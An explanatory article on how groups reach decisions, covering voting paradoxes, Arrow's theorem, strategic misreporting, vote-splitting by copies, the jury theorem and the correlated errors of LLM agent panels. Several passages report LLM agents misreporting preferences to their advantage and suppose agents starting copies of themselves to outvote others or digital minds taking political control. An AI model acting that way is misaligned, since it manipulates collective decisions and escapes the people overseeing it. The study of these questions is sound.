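# How groups of people and AI systems reach agreement, split, fight and decide

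## What a group decision is

A group decision is a choice that applies to several agents at once, such as a jury's verdict, a cabinet's budget or which side of the road a country drives on. An agent is anything that chooses between actions to pursue an aim, so a person, a company and a computer program can all be agents. Two bodies of theory deal with group decisions. Social choice theory studies procedures that combine group members' inputs into one result. Condorcet and Borda began it in eighteenth-century France, and Kenneth Arrow reworked it in the twentieth century. Game theory studies what happens when each agent picks its own action and the result depends on all of their actions. In the past few years, computer scientists have added a new kind of group, made up of programs that run on large language models.

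Groups reach an outcome, or fail to, in four broad ways. They may decide by rule, using a fixed procedure such as a vote. They may come to agree without a rule, as speakers do when they all start using the same name for a thing. They may split into camps that work against each other. Or they may end in conflict, where the members fight and all end up worse off than under some settlement they could have reached.

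### Preferences and judgements

Three friends, Ana, Ben and Chloe, want to eat out on a Monday. Ana would like Thai food best, Ben pizza and Chloe curry. These are preferences, or rankings of outcomes. The friends also disagree about whether the Thai restaurant opens on Mondays. This is a difference in judgement, meaning what they believe about a fact. If they find the door locked, whoever thought the restaurant was open was wrong, but nobody is wrong for liking curry.

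Preferences and judgements therefore have to be combined differently. When the friends combine preferences, they want a fair procedure, and they may disagree even if they know every relevant fact. It would be odd to give Ben's preference extra weight because he knows his own taste in pizza. When they combine judgements, they want the right answer, so a friend who has just telephoned the restaurant should count for more than two who are guessing.

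Judgements also depend on one another logically, which creates a separate difficulty. Suppose the friends can eat Thai tonight only if the restaurant is open and the last bus home runs late enough.

| | The restaurant is open | The bus runs late enough | We can eat there tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Chloe | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

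Majority rule picks the answer with more votes. Each friend's beliefs are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a similar example of a court with three judges, which Kornhauser and Sager described in 1986. Majorities find that the defendant had a contractual duty not to do something, that he did it, and that he is not liable. The court can infer "liable" from the first two findings, or it can count the votes on liability and get "not liable". Majority rule does not determine which method the court should use.

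A single vote often mixes preference and judgement. When Ben votes against the Thai restaurant, he may dislike the food or think the place is closed, and whoever counts the votes can't tell which.

### Two small games

Groups often decide without a ballot. For example, two people, A and B, want to meet for dinner but cannot reach each other, so each must pick a restaurant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) shows their payoffs in a table, where a higher number is better and A's payoff comes first.

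| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game, because both players want to match and neither cares which choice they match on. The standard tool for analysing it is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950. It is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent could do better by changing its own choice alone. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, test for one by supposing that all the players announce their choices at the same moment and asking whether anyone would want to reconsider. If both have said Luigi's, nobody would. The same is true of Fabio's, so the game has two equilibria of this simple kind. If A has said Luigi's and B has said Fabio's, each would want to change, but if both did, they would miss each other again.

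A second idea, used to compare outcomes, is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* calls an outcome "Pareto-dominated" if such a change is possible. Going from a mismatch to a match is a Pareto improvement. Going from Luigi's to Fabio's is not, because nobody gains. This idea therefore gives the pair a reason to match but not a way to choose the restaurant. For that they need something other than the payoffs, such as where they ate last time. The philosopher David Lewis based his 1969 account of convention on this gap. For him, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and it lasts because nobody has a reason to depart from it while the others keep to it.

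In the second game, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the partner serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but are promised early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on a minor charge.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
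| **A confesses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 3 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. If B confesses, A gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. A therefore does better by confessing whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both confess and each gets 1. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. It is also the only outcome that allows a Pareto improvement, since joint silence would give both players 2, while a change from any other outcome would leave at least one of them worse off. Only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) writes this order as T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for confessing alone, R (reward) for joint silence, P (punishment) for joint confession, and S (sucker) for staying silent alone.

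Real players do not always behave this way. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, had a pair of colleagues play such a game a hundred times. Holt and Roth write that players often managed some cooperation in that experiment and in many later ones. Flood's report on the experiment included Nash's answer that play over a hundred rounds does not show what is rational in a single round. Holt and Roth claim only that cooperation in such a game is unstable and hard to keep up because it is not an equilibrium.

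Once the diners have agreed on Luigi's, neither has any reason to break the agreement. But each suspect still gains by talking after both have promised to stay silent, so they need a contract, a threat, or the prospect of meeting again to give them a reason to keep the promise.

### One result, four routes

Even when a group agrees, "agree" can mean several things. Suppose the minutes of a five-person village hall committee record that it will spend £6,000 on patching the hall's leaking roof.

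If all five think patching the roof is best, they have a consensus, which means only that every member holds the same position. They could all be wrong, because the roof may be beyond repair.

Suppose three members of a committee want to patch a roof, two want a new one, and the committee votes. Its decision rule (the fixed procedure that turns the members' inputs into one decision) is majority vote, so the committee patches the roof. A majority decision doesn't require anyone to change their mind, so the other two may still think the patch is a waste of money.

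In a third version, two members wanted a new roof at £15,000 and three wanted to spend nothing this year. They agreed to patch the roof because both sides preferred that to another winter of argument. This is a compromise, and it differs from consensus in that every member would have preferred another option.

Finally, suppose the treasurer proposes patching, the chair asks whether anyone objects, and nobody speaks. One member agrees, one has stopped listening, and two would rather not quarrel with the treasurer. This is acquiescence, though many organisations call it consensus. Under the World Trade Organization's founding agreement, a body has decided "by consensus" if no member present "formally objects to the proposed decision" (quoted in South Centre's *Analytical Note on Implementation of Consensus in MC14 Preparations*, 2026).

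In *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, the political scientist Eva Krick (2017) treats tacit consent as a decision rule in its own right. Under this rule a proposal passes if nobody objects, whereas unanimity requires every member to say yes. Silence therefore doesn't show whether a decision has everyone's informed agreement, a bare majority, or one dominant member behind it. In principle a single objection stops the proposal. Krick doubts that most members can use this power, because those who obstruct may lose standing in the group and the chair can often fall back on a majority vote.

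Whether researchers count silent members can also change how much consensus they find. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) examined 100 small groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle by text chat about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. Shao found full consensus in 24% of the groups when he counted each silent member's last recorded answer. The figure rose to 57% when he counted only the members who had posted.

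### Groups of LLM agents

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent is a second program that chooses its actions by querying the model. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual design as a loop of observation, reasoning and action. The program sends the model instructions, the task and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a next step, such as a web search. The program carries out the search, adds the result to the record and queries the model again, until the model gives a final answer. Most agents also have a role ("you are the reviewer"), a set of tools and some form of memory.

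Designers connect several such agents in a few standard ways, and *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four. In a shared message pool, every agent writes to one common record and reads from it. In a decentralised structure, agents message one another directly. In a centralised structure, one agent hands out the work and collects the results, and the others need not talk to one another. In a layered structure, each layer of agents passes its output to the next. When the group has to give a single answer, the agents typically vote, talk until they agree, or leave the choice to a separate judge agent, according to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026).

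Each way of passing messages between agents has a weakness. If every agent messages every other, five agents produce 20 deliveries a round and 128 agents produce 16,256. A coordinator has to read everything, and the group stops if it crashes. A shared chat keeps working when a member is lost, but it grows longer with every agent added. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced the chat with a searchable store of messages, where each query returns only a few results. They tested it on research questions whose evidence was spread across many web documents. With about the same amount of computing, eight agents using the searchable store answered 60% of the questions correctly, compared with 26% for sixteen agents that all read one common record.

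Letting every agent message every other seems to help a group agree. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports tests in which agents could message only their neighbours in a network, and they reached consensus consistently only when all of them were neighbours. The network that suits agreement may therefore be a poor fit for dividing up work, though the comparison is loose because the two studies set different tasks.

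Unlike the members of a human committee, the members of these groups are often copies of one model. An operator can start the same program fifty times and, if each copy has a vote, control fifty votes. The copies can all write at once, and each takes seconds to write a message, so dozens of rounds of discussion fit into a few minutes. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) reports that a single observer misread a teammate 32% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% with Claude Opus 5.5, but the chance that three copies all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%.

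Copies of the same model can behave differently, because models usually choose their words with some randomness. How much they vary depends on the model. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares repeated runs of two coding agents with teams of human social scientists. It measures how much their statistical models overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Typical overlap was 0.70 for Codex and about 0.45 for both the other agent and the humans.

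Shao's study gave LLM agents the same card puzzle as the human groups. Each agent started with the answer that one real participant had held before the discussion, and then the agents talked. The 45 human groups in which everyone spoke reached full consensus 51% of the time. The matching LLM groups did so 85% of the time in the model's ordinary chat mode and 96% in its slower reasoning mode. Most of the evidence comes from one DeepSeek model, but a second model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people did. Shao then replaced the puzzle's well-known letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the agents could not just recall the published solution. In reasoning mode they still agreed in nearly every group, and in 74% of the groups they agreed on a wrong answer.

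## Voting: from many rankings to one choice

Majority voting is straightforward with two options, but problems start with three. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe, the friends choosing a restaurant, each rank all three kinds of food.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Thai | pizza | curry |
| Ben | pizza | curry | Thai |
| Chloe | curry | Thai | pizza |

They vote on two restaurants at a time. Ana and Chloe prefer Thai to pizza, so Thai wins by two votes to one. Pizza beats curry with the votes of Ana and Ben, and curry beats Thai with the votes of Ben and Chloe. Each friend's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the problem in 1785. None of the restaurants is a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other option head to head.

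If each friend picked one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6%, would produce a cycle. With three options and a very large electorate, the share is about 9%, and it grows with the number of options. Real voters don't rank at random, so these figures are only a baseline for comparison.

### Setting the order of the votes

Many committees vote on two proposals and then put the winner against the next one. If the friends start with Thai against pizza, Thai wins and then loses to curry. If they start with pizza against curry, pizza wins and then loses to Thai. If they start with Thai against curry, curry wins and then loses to pizza. The restaurant voted on last always wins, so whoever sets the order can get their favourite by putting it last.

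In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved how far this power, known as agenda control, extends. He treated options as points in a space with two or more dimensions and assumed that each voter prefers points nearer to their own ideal. A point that beats all the others exists only when the voters' ideals are arranged with unusual symmetry. Without such a point, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other.

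Suppose the friends need a site for a shared workshop, and each wants it close to home. Ben lives 4 km east of Ana, and Chloe lives 4 km north of her. Ben's brother, who sets the agenda, proposes one new site after another.

| Site, measured from Ana's house | Distance for Ana | For Ben | For Chloe | Who votes for the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km east, 1 km north (the start) | 1.4 km | 3.2 km | 3.2 km | |
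| 2.9 km east, 2.9 km north | 4.1 km | 3.1 km | 3.1 km | Ben and Chloe |
| 2.9 km east, 2.8 km south | 4.0 km | 3.0 km | 7.4 km | Ana and Ben |
| 6.7 km east, 1.1 km north | 6.8 km | 2.9 km | 7.3 km | Ben and Chloe |
| 6.6 km west, 1.1 km north | 6.7 km | 10.7 km | 7.2 km | Ana and Chloe |

Every move wins by two votes to one, but after four votes the workshop is farther from all three friends than it was at the start. If you draw a line through two friends' houses, a site and its mirror image across that line are equally far from both friends. Those two will therefore vote to move the workshop to a site slightly closer to them than the mirror image is, even though the move takes it farther from the third friend.

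This works only if the agenda setter knows everyone's preferences and controls every proposal, and the voters don't consider later votes when casting each one. If Chloe could propose going back to the first site, she would win three votes to none.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow looked for a procedure that would avoid these problems with voting on pairs. He listed the conditions it should meet and found that no procedure can meet them all. The table gives his conditions as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states them.

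| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works for any rankings the voters might have. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking from better to worse. It may contain ties but never a cycle. |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher. |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no single voter whose preferences the group ranking always follows. |
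| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | How the group ranks two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two. |

Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Voting on pairs, for example, fails the social ordering condition because it can produce a cycle.

To prove it, we assume that a procedure meets every condition except perhaps non-dictatorship, and then find the dictator. We start with a group of voters that can get Thai ranked above pizza when all its members want this and everyone else wants the opposite. Suppose the members rank Thai first, pizza second and curry third, while everyone else puts pizza first and ranks the other two as they like. Thai still comes above pizza, by independence, and pizza comes above curry, by weak Pareto, because everyone prefers it. The result has to be a ranking, so Thai comes above curry,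 however the outsiders rank those two. The same reasoning works for the other pairs, so a group that can win on one pair against everyone else can win on every pair. Such a group is called decisive.

Next, any decisive group with at least two members can be divided into two parts. Suppose one part has Ana's ranking from the cycle, the other has Ben's, and everyone outside the group has Chloe's. Both parts prefer pizza to curry, so the group ranking puts pizza above curry. If it also puts Thai above curry, the voters with Ana's ranking got their way on that pair against everyone else, and they are decisive by themselves. If it doesn't, curry is at least level with Thai, so pizza is above Thai too. Only the voters with Ben's ranking prefer pizza to Thai, so in that case they are decisive.

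Either way, a smaller group is decisive. The whole electorate is decisive by weak Pareto, so repeating the division eventually leaves a single decisive voter, who is a dictator.

No procedure can have all five properties, so we have to give up at least one. Few people would give up weak Pareto or accept a dictator. We could weaken social ordering by letting the group be indifferent between Thai and curry, and between curry and pizza, while still preferring Thai to pizza. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this leads to an oligarchy, a set of voters who get their way when they all agree and can each block what they dislike. If the oligarchy includes everyone, the procedure amounts to the unanimity rule, and the group has no preference whenever its members disagree.

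The Borda count violates independence. With three options, each ballot gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. In the friends' cycle, every restaurant gets three points. Suppose Ana and Chloe then move pizza to the top of their rankings and Ben moves it to the bottom of his. Pizza gets four points, curry three and Thai two. Curry now ranks above Thai instead of tying with it, though nobody has changed their mind about those two. Defenders of the Borda count reply that a voter who puts pizza between curry and Thai may care more about the difference than one who ranks them next to each other. But the positions can also depend on which other options someone chose to put on the ballot.

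Arrow allowed only rankings because he saw no meaningful way to compare how strongly two people feel. Ballots that let voters grade every option carry more information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them as a way around Arrow's theorem. Grades work well only if voters use them in roughly the same way, so that Ana's "good" means about the same as Ben's.

### Options on a line

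The best-known way out is to give up unrestricted domain, since in many decisions the voters' rankings follow a pattern. In one such pattern, called single-peaked preferences, the options lie on a line, and each voter has one favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. For example, suppose the five members of the village hall committee have single-peaked preferences about how much to spend on the roof, and their favourite amounts are £0, £3,000, £6,000, £9,000 and £15,000.

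The middle figure, £6,000, wins against any other. If someone proposes a larger amount, the members who want £0, £3,000 and £6,000 vote against it, and if someone proposes a smaller amount, the members who want £6,000, £9,000 and £15,000 vote against it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite is a Condorcet winner and majority votes never cycle.

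Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the friends' rankings cannot fit this pattern. When three options lie on a line, nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle one last. But each of the three restaurants is somebody's last choice, so none can be in the middle.

Members' preferences may not be single-peaked even when the options can be ordered by cost. A member who thinks the committee should either replace the roof properly or leave it alone ranks the cheap patch last, and a few such members can bring back the cycle. A second dimension can also cause a cycle, as the workshop did. Discussion before the vote may help. Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that participants' preferences in organised public deliberations became closer to single-peaked after discussion.

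### Resolving a cycle

When a cycle occurs, the group can use the size of each majority to choose a winner. Suppose fifteen people choose among the three restaurants. Six have Ana's ranking, four have Ben's and five have Chloe's. Thai beats pizza 11–4, pizza beats curry 10–5, and curry beats Thai 9–6, so the margins are 7, 5 and 3.

Markus Schulze's method compares chains of such victories, and a chain's strength is its smallest margin. The chain from Thai through pizza to curry has margins of 7 and 5, so its strength is 5. Curry's direct victory over Thai has a strength of only 3, so Thai ranks above curry. Thai's direct victory over pizza has a strength of 7, and pizza's chain back to Thai through curry has a strength of 3, so Thai also ranks above pizza and wins.

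In *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), Schulze proves that his method always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. The method is also independent of clones, so adding a second, nearly identical Thai restaurant to the list neither helps nor hurts Thai food. *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (2024) restates the result that the method gives a single winner whenever no two margins are equal. The three friends' margins are all 1, so they would still need a tie-break.

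Arrow's theorem still applies to this method. If the pizza place closes, curry beats Thai 9–6, so the choice between Thai and curry depends on whether pizza is on the ballot.

### Gaining by misreporting

So far the voters have been honest, but a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences. Suppose the friends vote first between Thai and pizza, then between the winner and curry. If everyone votes honestly, curry wins, which is Ana's last choice. If Ana votes as though pizza, her second choice, were her favourite, pizza beats Thai and then curry, both times with her vote and Ben's.

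Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences under any rule that picks one winner without using chance, allows at least three options to win, and doesn't make one voter a dictator. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem.

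The condition about chance matters because nobody gains by lying if the group draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. However, a single unrepresentative ballot may then decide the outcome.

Single-peaked preferences help here too. If the hall committee spends the median of the amounts its members write down, the member who wants £15,000 gains nothing by writing £100,000, because the median stays at £6,000. If the committee used the average, her lie would raise spending from £6,600 to £23,600. She can move the median only by writing less than £6,000, which would move it further from what she wants.

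### Is manipulation too hard to compute?

In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested another defence. Even when a voter could gain by misreporting their ranking, working out how might take too much computation under some rules.

Under many voting rules, a voter who knows the other ballots can quickly work out whether she can make a particular option win. Under the Borda count, she puts that option first, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that can go there without overtaking it. If at some point no option fits, no ballot will work. But Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick found that the problem is NP-hard under a rule that counts head-to-head wins and breaks ties by the strength of the opponents beaten. Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same in 1991 for a form of instant-runoff voting, in which the option with the fewest first places is repeatedly eliminated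 until one remains. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only moderately with the problem's size, and most computer scientists think none exists.

The problem grows with the number of options. Five options have only 120 possible rankings, and a computer can try them all in an instant. Ten have 3.6 million, and twenty have more than two quintillion. Most committees choose among a handful of options, so the defence never applied to them.

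Computational difficulty is a weak protection against misreporting even for long ballots, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and an NP-hard problem can still be easy nearly always. Toby Walsh reported in 2010 that a computer could quickly find a successful misreport, or prove that there was none, in almost every instant-runoff election he gave it. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan had a more general result in 2008 for elections with three options, random rankings, and a rule that treats the options alike and isn't close to a dictatorship. In such elections, the probability that a random misreport works falls only moderately as the number of voters grows, so a voter can keep trying different ones.

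Even a random ballot can help a voter manipulate a small election. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built 300 elections, with five voters and three to five options, in which a chosen voter could gain by misreporting. A ballot filled in at random succeeded 22% of the time. Of the five rules they tried, instant-runoff voting had the highest success rate, at 30%, even though it is hard to manipulate when there are many options. But random ballots also often made the result worse for the voter. On average they improved it by 0.05 places in the voter's ranking, compared with 1.26 places for the best possible ballot.

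Computer scientists sometimes made the stronger claim that manipulation under certain rules must take exponential time. They usually based this on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem about whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions. If the hypothesis held, the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT would double each time the number of variables grew by some fixed amount. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation found by a Claude model.

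This has limited consequences for elections. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that results derived from the hypothesis have lost their support but may still be true. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT and closely related problems, but it doesn't improve on existing methods for many other NP-hard problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Whether P equals NP is still open, so manipulation problems that were NP-hard before October are as hard as they were. Voters can't use the algorithm either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer's memory.

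Capable AI voters are a bigger threat to the 1989 hope than the new algorithm. Few people would spend an evening working out how best to lie on a committee ballot, but an LLM agent can write and run a search program in minutes. Some evidence comes from matching mechanisms, which use ranked lists to assign people to places such as schools. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested agents that knew everyone's preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, which favours applicants who rank a place first, agents misreported their preferences to their advantage. Under a more complicated mechanism, misreporting often left them worse off. They mostly told the truth under two mechanisms where lying cannot benefit them.

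Voters seldom know how others have voted, and this still protects an election. LLM agents that vote by posting to a shared record lose this protection, because the last to vote can read all the earlier votes. Collecting the ballots in secret and counting them together would restore it.

### Voters who can be copied

All these results assume a fixed number of voters, but software agents can copy themselves. Suppose five LLM agents are choosing between two plans, with three supporting plan X and two supporting plan Y. If one of Y's supporters starts two copies of itself, Y wins 4–3. X's supporters can then do the same, and in the end the side that can pay for more computing wins.

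Voters can also manipulate rules that are safe against lying by adding copies of themselves. If the committee member who wants to spend £15,000 adds two copies of herself, the median of the seven amounts is £9,000. If she adds four, the median is £15,000.

Makoto Yokoo and colleagues studied this problem in internet auctions, where one bidder can open many accounts. They called a mechanism false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by taking part under more than one identity. Vincent Conitzer applied the idea to voting in 2008 and found that, with two options, the best false-name-proof rule that treats both alike is to adopt an option if every ballot supports it and otherwise to toss a coin. If three votes against two gave X better than even odds, a supporter of Y could gain by adding ballots. So once both options have a supporter, the rule must ignore how many votes each has, and one dissenter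 among a hundred voters has an even chance of getting their way.

There are two ways to do better. If each extra identity costs something, a rule can let the majority's chance of winning grow with its lead, as long as a person never gains more from casting one more vote than the extra identity costs. Liad Wagman and Conitzer worked out rules of this kind. The other way works when preferences are single-peaked. Taiki Todo, Atsushi Iwasaki and Yokoo studied rules that start from a default, say £5,000 for the roof. The default stands if some members want to spend at least that much and others want to spend no more. If everyone wants to spend more, the committee spends the smallest amount anyone named, and if everyone wants to spend less, it spends the largest. Copies change nothing because only the smallest and largest amounts matter. For the same reason, the committee spends £5,000 whether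 one member or four wanted more.

These rules are for groups that can't tell who is behind a ballot. If a group can check identities, it can refuse to count the copies. That is easy to justify when the copies are tools, but harder if they are beings with interests of their own.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider that possibility in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. Digital minds could reproduce so quickly that they would soon form a huge majority, and ordinary democratic principles would then give them control of the state, including its taxes and property law. To test whether limits would be fair, Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would do if humans could duplicate themselves. They expect people would change the constitution so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones", for instance by making a creator share one vote with all the copies. Under that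 rule, the member and the four copies would each have a fifth of a vote, and the median would go back to £6,000.

Sharing a vote becomes harder to defend once the copies have lived separately for years and disagree. Each has a fifth of a vote, while an identical mind that someone built from scratch has a whole one. This is hard to reconcile with Shulman and Bostrom's own principle that how a being came into existence should not affect its moral status. In the later *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman answer that two beings can have the same moral status but different political rights if there are strong practical reasons. Their example is limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that nobody has a motive to make them.

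Someone who wants more votes could also get around vote-sharing by building a thousand slightly different minds that all support the same party. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. Regulation seems better because it doesn't require an official to decide which minds are copies, but someone has to enforce it before the new voters are numerous enough to repeal it.

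### How language models fill in a ballot

LLM agents already vote in groups of agents, and some cast trial ballots on behalf of people. In early experiments, irrelevant details affected their choices. In *LLM Voting* (2024), Yang and colleagues had models such as GPT-4 vote on which city projects to fund and compared them with 180 people. The order of the projects and the ID number given to each simulated voter both affected the models' votes, according to a summary in *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024). Yang and colleagues didn't vary the order for their human voters, so they couldn't tell whether it would have affected people less.

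In *Generative AI voting* (2024, with data up to August 2025), models filled in ballots for real voters from descriptions of their personal traits. They reproduced human choices more consistently on simple ballots than on complex ones. In one set of elections, the same 3,314 voters had chosen one option, then approved as many as they liked, and then scored each one. A more detailed ballot might help with Arrow's problem, but a model is also more likely to get it wrong.

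Newer models are less sensitive to order, at least when the list is short. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice exam questions and found less bias in larger models. Telling the models to think step by step reduced the bias in almost all of them. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), models ranked five answers at a time, and an answer's position in the list had a correlation of only 0.047 with its final rank.

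Studies conflict on whether models favour options near the top of a long list. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models increasingly did so as the number of options grew, and reversing the numbers on the options showed that the numbering didn't account for the effect. But in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models chose almost evenly across a list of 48 songs, and people favoured certain positions more than the models did. The results may differ because the tasks did. Choosing a song is a matter of taste, whereas *Overwhelmed by Choice* used questions with a correct answer, and a model that struggles to find that answer may settle for an option it has already read.

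Even a slight bias matters when many voters share it. In the test with five answers, an answer's chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% in the worst position to 22.4% in the best. If a thousand copies of such a model voted on five equally good options, all listed in the same order, the option in the best position would get about 224 votes and the one in the worst about 179. Whoever wrote the list would therefore have a good chance of picking the winner. Shuffling the options separately for each voter removes that advantage and takes almost no effort.

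## Pooling judgements: when a group knows more than its members

When a group votes on a question of fact, one answer is right. In the same 1785 book that described the voting cycle, Condorcet worked out how often the majority chooses that answer.

Suppose three committee members judge whether the hall roof will last another winter. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, a little more often than any one member. With eleven such members the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

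Condorcet's jury theorem is the general result. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: there are two options, all members are equally likely to be right, each is right more often than wrong, and they vote independently. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy in groups with an odd number of members rises toward 100% as the group grows. If members are right less than half the time, the majority's accuracy instead falls toward zero. A majority of 101 people who are each right 40% of the time is right only about 2% of the time.

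### When members share their mistakes

Real groups seldom meet the independence condition. The committee members may all have read the same surveyor's report, for example. Suppose that with probability ρ they all rely on the report, which is right with probability p, and otherwise each judges independently with the same accuracy p. If M is the accuracy that the jury theorem gives for a group of that size, the majority's accuracy is

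ρp + (1 − ρ)M.

M is at most 1, so the group's accuracy is at most 1 − ρ(1 − p). With ρ = 0.5 and p = 0.6, a group of three is right 62.4% of the time and a group of 101 about 79%. Adding more members cannot raise accuracy above 80%, because everyone relies on a wrong report a fifth of the time.

A large group can fall short of even that ceiling. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of language models that give trading signals, uses a model in which members vote independently on each question, but their shared chance of being right depends on how hard the question is. With average accuracy still at 60% and the correlation between any two members at 0.5, as in the committee example, a group of unlimited size is right only about 62% of the time. On the hard questions most members are wrong, so adding members makes the wrong answer more likely to win. The correlation between pairs of members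 is therefore not enough to determine how well a large group can do.

### Panels of AI models

Developers often have several language models answer a question or grade a piece of work and then take the majority view. This helps more when the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but the more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

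Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Kohli's nine models, from seven companies, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, making them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent above 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases.

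The correct answer in this test was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and a third of the sentence pairs came from those that people disagreed about most. So some of the shared "errors" may come from ambiguous sentences that the models all read the same way. But panels also did badly on a legal exam. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

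| Task | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set (Kohli) | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set (Kohli) | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (Kohli) | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law, 15 models (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Comparing the panels with the best model is a little unfair, because a group often doesn't know in advance which member is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first set, so the vote scored higher than a judge picked at random would on average.

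Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) explain in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* why using models from different developers may do little to reduce shared errors. If two models each accept a share e of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability e² + ρe(1 − e). For example, if each model accepts a quarter of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 13% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11%, while halving each model's error rate instead reduces it to 5.5%.

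Gorbett and colleagues measured those two correlations for pairs of models from the same family and from different families, using one way of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. The share of false claims that fooled both models fell only from 9.8% in same-family pairs to 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

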